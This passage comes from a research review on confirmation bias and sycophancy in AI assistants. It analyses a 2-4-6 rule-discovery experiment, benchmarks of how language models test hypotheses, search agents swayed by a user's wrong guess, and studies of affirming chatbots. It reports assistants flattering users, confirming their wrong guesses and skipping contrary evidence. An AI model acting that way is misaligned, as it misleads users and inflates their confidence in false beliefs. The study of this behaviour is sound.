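| Confirming | 9 of 107 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 6 of 101 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The paper reports only percentages, so the counts in the table are reconstructed. They match those percentages, add up to 504, and reproduce the published test statistic for the difference among the five groups (χ² = 28.02, p < .001).

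Most of that difference comes from the random group. A standard chi-squared test on the other four groups gives a p-value of about .22, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that those four assistants differed in how many people found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths had predicted, and registered in advance, that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming assistant than with the disconfirming one. The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the confirming assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). In their permutation tests, which shuffled participants between groups thousands of times, chance produced a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the true rates were 14.1% and 8.4%, an experiment with about 100 people in each group would detect the difference only about a third of the time at best, so the result doesn't show that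 the two assistants were equally good.

The default assistant did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, by 8.2 points (p = .043). That result depends on a one-sided test, which Batista and Griffiths had preregistered and which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 16.6 points worse to 0.1 points better, so it just includes zero.

The rates for the default and confirming assistants differed by 2.5 points (p = .686). Batista and Griffiths call the two groups statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 points as equivalent. That margin is generous when one rate is 5.9%, because a true rate of 17%, nearly three times as high, would also count as equivalent.

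The paper's headline claim, that unbiased examples made discovery five times as common, comes from comparing the random and default groups. The discovery rate was 23.6 percentage points higher in the random group, with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0 (p < .001). Batista and Griffiths present the comparison as exploratory, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap this large. The factor of five is less certain because only six people in the default group found the rule. Based on the reconstructed counts, the true ratio could plausibly be from about two to eleven.

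### How confidence changed

The effects on confidence were much larger and clearer. Batista and Griffiths subtracted each person's first rating from the third, which they could do for 512 people. The assistant a person had used accounted for 36% of the variation in these changes.

Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming assistant and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming one, a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.04, p < .001). The difference was almost as large among people who failed to find the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. Confidence rose slightly with the default assistant, by 5.4 points (p = .009), and this group did not differ significantly from the confirming group (p = .159). The default and random groups differed by nearly two standard deviations.

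The paper's text gives changes in confidence, not the ratings themselves. Ratings could not go below zero, so the random group's average fall of 56.8 points means its first ratings averaged at least that high. Everyone had seen the same first triple, so the confirming group may have started out about as confident. If it did, its final ratings averaged at least 66, yet only 8.4% of its members were right.

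By the same reasoning, the random group's final average confidence was between 0 and 43. Since 29.5% of that group were right, a fall of this size could have brought their confidence about in line with their accuracy.

The rise in the confirming group is in the direction the Bayesian argument predicts, but it is small. In the worked example with ten even numbers, one fitting triple took an ideal user from 71% to 99.7%, while real participants gained 9.5 points from two fitting triples. They may have started too near the top of the scale to rise much, or they may have given the assistant's examples less weight than an ideal but trusting user would.

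The rise in confidence also doesn't show that participants took the examples for random draws from the true rule, as the argument assumes. People may simply become more confident when nothing contradicts them. Wason's students grew sure of wrong rules too, after triples they had invented themselves turned out to fit. A follow-up experiment could test this by telling some participants that the assistant picks its triples to match their guess. If the rise depends on a false belief about where the examples come from, it should disappear in that group.

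### Random examples and chosen counterexamples

Random triples did 15 points better than triples chosen to prove the participant wrong. A standard test on the reconstructed counts gives a p of about .01 for this gap, but Batista and Griffiths did not plan or report the comparison.

The advantage of known positives, which Klayman and Ha described, explains why random examples beat examples that fit a person's guess, but not why they beat chosen counterexamples. Nearly every random triple of even numbers breaks the rule "increases by 2", so an assistant that gives random examples refutes that guess almost as reliably as one that chooses counterexamples.

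The paper's example of a disconfirming triple suggests a reason, though this is an inference that the experiment did not establish. The triple 2-8-14 breaks "increases by 2" but still goes up in equal steps, so a participant can keep most of the old idea and change "by 2" to "by the same amount". If the next triple is 2-4-10, the participant can give up equal steps and settle on "even numbers in increasing order". That guess is still wrong because order doesn't matter, but the task ended with that round, before a third counterexample, such as 6-2-4, could show this.

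The triple 18-4-10 rules out fixed steps, equal steps and increasing order. About one random triple in six is in increasing order, so both triples a participant saw would be increasing about one time in 36. Nearly everyone in the random group should therefore have seen evidence against every rule that depends on increasing order.

A counterexample can strengthen a user's belief in another wrong rule. In the worked example with ten even numbers, only 20 of the 1,000 triples rise in equal steps. A user who treats 2-8-14 as a random draw will consider it 50 times as probable under "even numbers rising in equal steps" (one in 20) as under "all even" (one in 1,000). The assistant's message refutes her guess but gives her strong grounds for a slightly wider one that is also false.

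The confidence ratings fit this account. If people in the disconfirming group could adjust their rule after each counterexample, they should have lost some confidence but not most of it. They lost 20.6 points, compared with 56.8 in the random group. However, the ratings would look much the same if the disconfirming assistant had sometimes failed to follow its instructions, and the paper includes no check for this.

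The assistant could not have followed both of its instructions once a participant guessed "all even". That guess is the true rule, so no triple can satisfy the rule and break the guess. If the assistant showed a triple with an odd number, it would have pushed the participant away from the right answer. The chat records would show which explanation is correct, because they contain each guess and the triple that followed it.

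About 70% of people did not find the rule even when given random examples. Ruling out a wrong hypothesis doesn't reveal the right one, and someone who had thought only about the gaps between the numbers may have seen no pattern in 18-4-10. Others may have gone too far and concluded that any three numbers would do. Examples that fit the rule cannot correct that mistake, because every even triple is also consistent with "any three numbers". Participants would have corrected it if they could have tried 1-3-5 and been told "no".

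### Praise and the choice of triples

The agreeable assistant was instructed to give praise, and the confirming assistant was instructed to choose fitting triples, so either instruction could explain a difference between their groups. But the groups' discovery rates were close, at 11.8% and 8.4%.

The agreeable assistant is easier to compare with the default one, since both were free to choose their triples. Twelve people found the rule with the agreeable assistant and six with the default, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p of about .15 on the reconstructed counts). The comparison shows no sign that enthusiasm lowers discovery, but it isn't good evidence that enthusiasm is harmless, because an instruction to praise people may change which triples a model picks as well as how it talks. To isolate the effect of praise, an experimenter would have to fix the triples in advance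 and vary only the words around them.

Batista and Griffiths describe the default assistant as behaving indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm. They suggest several possible causes. A model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it. Training on users' ratings may have made it more likely to agree, because agreement pleases people. It may also favour examples that continue the conversation smoothly, or a stated opinion may change how it processes the rest of the conversation.

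All of these explain why the default assistant would choose fitting triples, but the paper does not report which triples it chose, so the conclusion rests on the similar outcomes. The assistant might instead have offered series such as 10-20-30, which break "increases by 2" but suggest equal steps, and this could also produce a low discovery rate. The rise in confidence favours Batista and Griffiths's reading, because people who saw their guesses fail usually became less sure. But the assistant could also have raised confidence by telling people that they were doing well. Sorting the default assistant's triples by whether they fit the participant's latest guess would test this reading directly.

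### Missing answers, scoring and the model

In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Some may have quit because the random triples baffled them, which would inflate that group's discovery rate.

This problem is too small to explain the main result. If the five groups were about equal in size, each began with roughly 111 people. Counting everyone who left the random group without making a final guess as a failure would lower its success rate from 29.5% to about 25%, still far above the other groups' rates. If confidence had not changed for those with missing ratings, the random group's average confidence would have fallen by about 48 points instead of 57. The problem could more easily explain smaller gaps, such as the one between the confirming and disconfirming groups.

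Batista and Griffiths also departed from their registered plan. They had intended to exclude everyone with incomplete data, but more people finished in some groups than in others, so they used a language model to recover partial answers from the chats. They replaced the planned chi-squared tests with permutation tests, which require fewer assumptions when successes are rare. They had planned to mark guesses with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but used the Gemini model because it was cheaper and available through their university.

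The paper discloses all three changes, and none looks like an attempt to obtain a better result. The choice of marker matters most, because marking a few borderline answers differently would change the low success rates considerably. With six successes among 101 people, three mistakes in one direction would change the rate from 5.9% to 3.0% or 8.9%. The paper reports no comparison with human markers.

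The discovery rates also describe only the final guess. Some people probably guessed "even numbers" as soon as they saw 2-4-6, and the confirming assistant would have given them no reason to change their minds. According to the Bayesian derivation, fitting examples leave a group's average belief where it started, so testing it requires comparing first and last guesses. The published rates are consistent with 8% of the confirming group having the rule in the first round, which would match the derivation, but also with 15% having it, which would mean the assistant led people away from the correct rule.

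The task was also short and abstract, and participants had little to lose by being wrong. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge this and are unsure whether an assistant would have more or less influence on political and social beliefs. People hold such beliefs more firmly than guesses about numbers, so the beliefs may be harder to shift. But developers also train models heavily to avoid giving offence on these subjects, which could make assistants more one-sided. Batista and Griffiths add that matching a user's ideas is often the right thing to do in creative work.

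All five assistants used the chat version of GPT-5.1, which other researchers can no longer easily run. OpenAI shut it down for developers on July 23, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. This hardly affects the random, confirming and disconfirming conditions, since a short script could choose those triples as well as a chatbot. But the default condition's result describes what this model did without instructions, and repeating it with a newer model would show how the newer model behaves.

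### What the experiment cannot show about users' own tests

Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias in Wason's original task. The confirming group showed confirmation bias in the sense of unjustified confidence, but the experiment could not have detected it in the sense of seeking evidence that fits one's own hypothesis. Wason's students chose every triple after the first, whereas the participants in this experiment chose none, so there is no record of positive and negative tests to compare. The participants also could not stop early or keep looking.

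The experiment also had no group that worked without an assistant. Batista and Griffiths write that the default chatbot "suppressed" discovery, but they base this on a comparison with an assistant that gave random examples. People working alone don't receive random examples, and they might have found the rule more or less often than the default group. The figure of about one in five from the standard 2-4-6 task can't replace the missing group, because that task used a different true rule and let people test triples themselves.

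Conlon and Schwardmann's own study shows how much a comparison group with no chat can matter. Compared with having no chat, using the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The more sycophantic chatbot left them further apart than the ordinary one did. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, they could have concluded that sycophantic advice drives people to extremes. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 0.12 standard deviations.

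Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart. It would therefore be unwise to assume without a test that people who work alone would do better than the default group.

### An experiment with self-chosen tests

A study of whether agreeable assistants reduce falsification would use Wason's procedure and add an assistant. Participants would state their current hypothesis before proposing each triple, and a simple program would answer yes or no according to the true rule. The program should be separate from the assistant so that flattery could never change the answer. Some participants would work alone, and the rest would get a reply from the assistant each time they stated a hypothesis.

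| Group | What the assistant does after each stated hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Alone | No assistant |
| Neutral | Acknowledges the hypothesis and asks for the next triple |
| Praise | Compliments the participant's thinking without a verdict on the hypothesis |
| Endorsement | Says that the hypothesis is right |
| Fitting examples | Shows a triple that satisfies both the hypothesis and the true rule |
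| Unbiased examples | Shows a random triple that satisfies the true rule |

Comparing the neutral group with people working alone would show the effect of having an assistant. Comparing each of the last four groups with the neutral group would show what praise, endorsement or a particular kind of example adds. When no triple satisfies both the hypothesis and the true rule, the fitting-examples assistant should say nothing, and the researchers would need to record how often that happens.

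Participants should decide when to stop testing. *Failing to Falsify* has language models alternate between tests and guesses for a fixed number of turns, which makes models easy to compare. With people talking to an agreeable assistant, a fixed number of turns would make it impossible to see whether they stop testing too soon, which is one of the main effects in question. The experimenter should also not say whether a rule is right until the end, as in Gorman and Gorman's version of the task.

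The researchers would count the triples each person tried and how many of them were negative tests. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-discovery games for language models, similarly measures the share of tests in a game that are positive and calls it "confirmation bias". That label is reasonable there because its designers chose games in which positive tests would rarely refute the player's hypothesis. It would be misleading for rules where positive tests can often refute a hypothesis.

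The experiment needs several true rules because the effect of discouraging negative tests may depend on the rule. When the rule is "increasing order", only negative tests can expose the usual first guess as wrong, so an assistant that discourages them should lower the discovery rate. When the rule is narrower than most first guesses, the same assistant might not do any harm. The researchers should also count falsifications directly, meaning answers that contradict the hypothesis a person held at the time.

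Another measure comes from Samiei and colleagues, who calculated how much each test narrowed down the possibilities in their experiment on objects that switch on a machine. They counted the explanations still consistent with the evidence before and after a test:

information gained = log₂(number before / number after)

A test that reduces 32 possible explanations to 8 provides two bits of information. Measuring triples this way would show whether people with an agreeable assistant choose less informative ones, whatever kind of test they use. Number rules are harder to count than sets of objects, so the researchers would have to settle on a list of plausible rules beforehand, perhaps from the guesses of earlier participants.

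Samiei and colleagues' method of pairing participants could also separate an assistant's effect on the tests people choose from its other effects on them. New participants, with no assistant, would watch a record of the triples another person had tested and the answers to them. Some would see the tests of a person who had used an agreeable assistant, and others the tests of someone who had worked alone. The record would leave out the assistant's messages and examples. If the first group found the rule less often, the assistant must have made its users' tests less informative, since the new participants had no contact with it. If the two groups did equally well but the original assisted users had done worse than people working alone, the harm would have come from how those users interpreted their results, or from the examples they had received.

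Such a study would have to be much larger than the one by Batista and Griffiths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the discovery rate from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 people per group. Detecting the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% with the same probability would take about 480 per group. Comparing how much people test should take fewer participants, because everyone provides a count of triples whether or not they find the rule.

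## How language models test their own and their users' hypotheses

Batista and Griffiths's chatbot had the true rule from the start. Outside the laboratory, an assistant often has no more access to the answer than the user does, so its help depends partly on how well it tests hypotheses. A stuck user may ask it what to try next. If it mostly suggests cases that fit the current guess, those tests will probably miss an error that the user's own positive tests missed.

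An assistant may treat its own guess differently from a user's. Rule-discovery games show how a model tests its own guesses, because it plays alone. Researchers have to give the model a user's guess, preferably a wrong one, to learn what it does with it.

### Number games

*Failing to Falsify* tested eight language models on a version of the 2-4-6 task with many different rules. It tested three of them both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of eleven. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

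Each game began with a triple that fitted the true rule and three others. The numbers −77, 75 and −47, for example, are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of three, and have the largest number in the middle. On each of 45 turns, the model stated a guess and then proposed a triple. A program answered yes or no to each triple but never commented on the guesses. The researchers counted a game as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later dropped it.

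Like Wason, they measured the ratio of negative to positive tests, comparing each triple with the guess just before it. In one example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the true rule is "all even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets two yeses and keeps its guess, which 2-4-6 would have refuted.

With a prompt adapted from Wason's instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every setting, the models ran more positive tests than negative ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 negative tests for each positive test. GPT-4o found nine of the 80 rules, each on its first guess. Across the other 71 games, it ran more than 3,000 tests without finding the rule.

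Models tended to find more rules in settings with higher ratios, where more of their tests were negative, but other factors also mattered. Turning on reasoning helped all three Qwen3 models find more rules, even though it made their tests more positive. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish useful negative tests from useless ones. The researchers justify the ratio by noting that their rules are generally broad, but three of the 16 rules in the final test (all primes, all cubes, and all numbers ending in 1) are very narrow, each covering at most about one in 500 possible triples. A model that guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all ending in 1" can refute its guess with the positive test 3-5-7.

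### Prompts and training that changed the tests

The researchers then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. In one, they asked the model to find two rules, DAX and MED, and in the other, they told it to build triples from opposites. The table shows the average share of rules found.

| Prompt | Six settings with reasoning | Five settings without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 19% |
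| Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Two rules | 57% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is an average across the two prompts that includes only the settings with reasoning. Without reasoning, the opposites prompt helped a little, while the two-rule prompt made results worse.

The benefit also depended heavily on the rule. For the three rules about signs, such as "all positive", the six reasoning settings together solved 13 of 90 games with the ordinary prompt, 23 with the opposites prompt and 65 with the two-rule prompt. For rules about number properties, such as "all prime", the two-rule prompt lowered the total from 97 of 150 to 86. Gale and Ball had found that people benefited from a second rule only when it drew attention to the right contrast, and something similar may be happening here.

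Some gains came without more negative testing. QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with the opposites prompt, while its ratio hardly changed. The researchers also tested the Qwen3 models with a list of possible rules, telling them that each was equally likely. The opposites prompt then roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rates stayed between 77% and 79%. The researchers suspect that the game had become too easy for strategy to matter much. The prompt may also normally help models think of new rules, which they don't need to do when they have a full list.

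With training, the models kept some of the improvement without the special prompt. The researchers collected the tests that Qwen3-32B proposed under the opposites prompt and trained the same model to produce them under the ordinary one. Its success rate rose from 41% to 64%, and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.33. The success rate of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, trained on the larger model's tests, rose from 21% to 59%. Part of that gain came from imitating a stronger model, since training on tests the larger model proposed under the ordinary prompt was enough to raise the rate to 44%.

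The trained models then played a game with objects that switch on a machine, much like the one Samiei and colleagues gave to adults. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% without any training on that game, though the opposites prompt alone got it to 86%. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests, showed no clear improvement on the game but got better at correcting its answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it solved 60% of the problems from one competition, up from 33% before training. Because the researchers pointed out each wrong answer, this result shows how the model responds to being wrong, not whether it looks for its own mistakes.

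### Word games that need negative tests

The games in *FALSIFYBENCH* avoid the problem of narrow rules by deliberately leading the player to a first guess that is too narrow. The player sees three items from a small category, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, while the true rule is a much larger one, such as "animals". If the player guesses "vertebrates" and tests more vertebrates, every answer is yes. Testing three insects would also get a yes, which would refute the guess.

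Twelve models each played 100 of these games, with at most 20 turns per game. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, were mostly a generation newer than those in the number games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most rules, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without reasoning found 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano found 12%.

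Positive tests made up 27% of the tests run by GPT-5.2-Chat and 66% to 82% of those run by the models without reasoning. Across the twelve models, those that ran more positive tests tended to find fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). In a statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games, the estimated chance of success is about 75% when a fifth of the tests are positive and about 20% when four-fifths are.

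These figures show an association, because the researchers did not change how the models tested. They call negative testing the "primary driver" of success, but a hard game could lead to both failure and more positive tests. In GPT-5.2-Chat's own games, positive tests made up about 20% of tests when it won and 50% when it lost. Differences between models therefore can't be the whole explanation, but some of its games were much harder than others. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule every time the answer was "animals", while most models found "artifacts" in 30% of games or fewer.

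For each test, GPT-5-Mini classified how the player's hypothesis related to the true rule. For almost all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted a hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and it fell steeply as positive testing rose (−0.94).

Llama-4-Maverick partly compensated for its weak tests by guessing. It announced almost seven rules per game and discarded those that got the reply "Incorrect", much as Wason's students relied on the experimenter to tell them when they were wrong. There was no such feedback in the number games, and a user with an open question can't provide it either.

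Losing games also contained more hypotheses that overlapped with the true rule without lying inside it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in losses than in wins. In 92% of its losses, the model made at least one guess about the words themselves, for instance that all the items begin with the same letter. Either a positive or a negative test can refute such a guess, so more negative testing would not necessarily have helped the model, which needed a better hypothesis.

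### Confidence and the decision to stop

A model also has to decide when it has tested a hypothesis enough. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, studied this with Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule by seeing which cards the dealer accepts. The original version covered 12 models, and a longer version on the website of Hugging Face, the AI company where Louapre works, covers 15, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

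A correct guess earned one point less for each turn the player waited, and a wrong guess lost the player two points. A player should therefore guess when it thinks the probability p that its rule is right is greater than 2(1 − p), which means above 67%. The models also reported their confidence every turn. When they reported 80%, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

Most of the models waited until they reported more than 67% confidence, which partly protected them from their errors. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated and solved 97% of its games, but it kept testing for 4.6 turns on average after it had found the rule. This lowered its score, but it might be a good habit in an assistant, whose users can lose more from a confident mistake than from a few extra tests.

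Louapre did not analyse which cards the models chose, so the benchmark does not measure positive testing. However, models scored 25 points on average when the rule was "only spades" and 20 when it was "no spades", and a habit of positive testing could explain the gap. Three-quarters of the cards satisfy "no spades", and by Klayman and Ha's calculation, positive tests lose their advantage when more than half of all cases fit the rule. Greater familiarity with rules that name what is allowed could also explain the gap.

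### Hypotheses that nothing is there

Some errors survive because nobody raises the right alternative. A scientist who expects a drug to work should also consider the null hypothesis that it has no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, looked for null hypotheses in the output of 26 models. They gave the models the research puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, without the scientists' hypotheses, and asked them to propose as many hypotheses as the scientists had.

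The scientists had predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did this much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Access to web search made little difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scientists could draw on preliminary results missing from the puzzle. It also covers only the hypotheses that models propose, not how they test them.

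Bao and colleagues also asked models to rate hypotheses from one to nine. Experts gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points. The paper describes this as a kind of sycophancy, but the label fits awkwardly because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the scientists' own hypotheses an average of 4.36 for novelty and AI-written ones 6.67. Whatever its cause, the lack of low scores matters to a user who wants an opinion on an idea, since a mild "promising" may carry almost no information.

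### Search agents with a user's wrong guess

In all these studies, models worked on puzzles without seeing a user's opinion. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool and asked them questions about invented people and events, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one condition, the user also suggested a wrong name as the likely answer, followed by "but I'm not sure — can you check?"

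Each question came with a small collection of short documents. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, three later documents named the wrong author, and the rest were irrelevant. An agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total. Because the names were fictional, it could not answer from memory. Too many of Claude Fable 5's replies were missing for a fair comparison, which left nine models with about 200 questions each.

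The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both among the newest models in the study, so recent models differ widely in how much a wrong guess affects them. Misleading evidence did affect Opus 5 in a separate experiment, where it was 26 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the first document in the search results contained that answer instead of the right one.

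An agent may never retrieve a document that contradicts a user's guess, may see one in the results but not open it, or may open one and still give the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu recorded each step. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without a user's guess to the result for the same questions with a wrong guess. The last column covers only cases in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

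| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it | Still gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
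| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the evidence. When Sol opened a document that contradicted the user, it never gave the user's wrong answer. Luna put the user's suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user had not mentioned it. The search tool matched keywords, so searches with that name brought up documents that supported it. This resembles positive testing, but Xiao and Yu point out that they cannot separate a preference for supporting evidence from copying of the user's words.

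Qwen3-Next usually had the evidence in its search results but didn't open it. GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it and still became more likely to side with the user. The agent here also has to decide which sources to trust, and a user's opinion can influence that judgement without changing the search.

### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

For six of the models, Xiao and Yu repeated the questions with an extra instruction in the background prompt. In one version, they told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". In another, they told it to open at least one source supporting "each candidate answer you have seen". The table shows how many points of accuracy each instruction added when the user's guess was wrong.

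| Model | Seek evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling Sol to seek contrary evidence recovered nearly all of the 42 points it had lost. Telling it to read both sides recovered half as much, perhaps because an agent that has searched only for the user's candidate may not have seen another one, and so can follow the instruction without doing anything more.

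Results from the other models show that counting how often an agent opens contrary evidence isn't enough. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points although it opened contrary evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction must have changed mainly how it used the documents. This gain was larger than the amount by which the wrong guess had lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the instruction might also help when the user offers no guess. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence 7 points more often but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu treat these trials as exploratory and do not claim to know which instruction suits which kind of failure.

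### Why models test this way

Batista and Griffiths suggested several reasons why the default GPT-5.1 assistant in their experiment might have favoured examples that fit the user's hypothesis. The later studies help assess three of them: following the user's instructions, training on users' approval, and keeping to the direction of the conversation.

Instruction following explains the GPT-5.6 models' searches well. The user named a candidate and asked the agent to check it, and searching for that name is a natural way to do so. Adding one sentence to the instructions made Sol search more widely, so it was able to, but it apparently didn't interpret the original request as calling for a wider search. Instruction following doesn't explain how the models test their own guesses, though. In the number games, the task was to find the true rule and the prompt included no request to verify a guess,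 but the models still ran mostly positive tests.

Training on approval could explain why an agent sides with a user, but it is harder to see how it would affect a number game, where there is no user to please. Models may have learned a general habit of affirmation and carried it over to such games, but the one piece of direct evidence counts against this. Bao and colleagues compared models with their base versions, which have not gone through later training on people's preferences, and found that the base versions did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The paper offers another explanation for the shortage of null hypotheses, which is that scientists seldom publish null results, so models seldom encounter them in their training text.

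Agents may also side with a user for reasons other than flattery. A correct guess from the user raised the agents' accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, so some trust in users is useful. Xiao and Yu say their results are compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. They also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, which had smaller and less consistent effects than a user's guess. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the user, because the agents' own hypotheses had different content and were not always wrong.

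Another of their experiments gives the best evidence that models tend to continue a line of inquiry because it is already in the conversation, whoever began it. They filled the agent's history with either ten dead-end searches or an equal length of irrelevant searches, and recorded whether the agent then changed direction. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of cases after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the dead-end ones. Seven of the other eight models tested showed smaller drops, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's notes instead of the agent's own made no detectable difference.

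This tendency alone cannot explain the effect of users' guesses, because the two mainly affected different models. Opus 5 became 15 points less likely to change direction after a dead end but resisted the user's wrong guess. Luna became only 3.6 points less likely to do so, but the wrong guess lowered its accuracy by 43.5 points.

The causes probably differ between models and tasks. A more decisive experiment would give the same wrong hypothesis to one model before and after preference training, attributing it sometimes to the user and sometimes to a stranger. If seeking approval is the cause, the later version should search less widely than the earlier one mainly when the hypothesis is attributed to the user.

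## What users check after an assistant agrees with them

When an AI agent goes along with a user's wrong guess, the user can still catch the error by consulting another source or trying a case that the guess rules out. Few experiments on agreeable assistants record whether users do this. Most end with the conversation and measure how certain or how right people feel. Certainty matters because people who feel certain have less reason to keep testing, but someone could feel sure that a number rule is "add two each time" and still try 1-4-9, which breaks that rule. To find out whether agreement makes people look less for evidence against their beliefs, researchers have to record what people ask, look up or try next.

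### How sure people feel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how ratings after an agreeable reply differed from those after a critical one.

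| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a detectable difference to these ratings. An October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered 1,604 of the participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added the experiment on the reply's supposed author.

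The chatbots in these experiments either approved or disapproved, so the gap between the groups could mean that agreement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* had more comparison groups, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In one, 1,083 people chatted with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their views, questioned them, or had no special instructions, and the rest talked about cats and dogs. Another 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or healthcare with GPT-5. A further 1,183 took part in the experiment that separated one-sided facts from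 validation.

Affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that these experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The results therefore apply to chatbots instructed to agree, and ordinary ones may have weaker effects.

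In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral chatbot by having a second language model remove any validating phrases from the replies. Their longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had no chatbot, and the others had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The sycophantic chatbot left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not detectably more certain than the neutral one. It also had no detectable effect on how they rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06).

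The difference in topics may explain why certainty rose in the political experiments but not here. One-sided facts caused the rise in those experiments, and a conversation about whether to end a friendship gives an assistant fewer facts to select from. If this is the reason, an assistant that only validates a user's hypothesis may raise certainty much less than one that also supplies examples that fit it.

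### Feeling that the matter is settled

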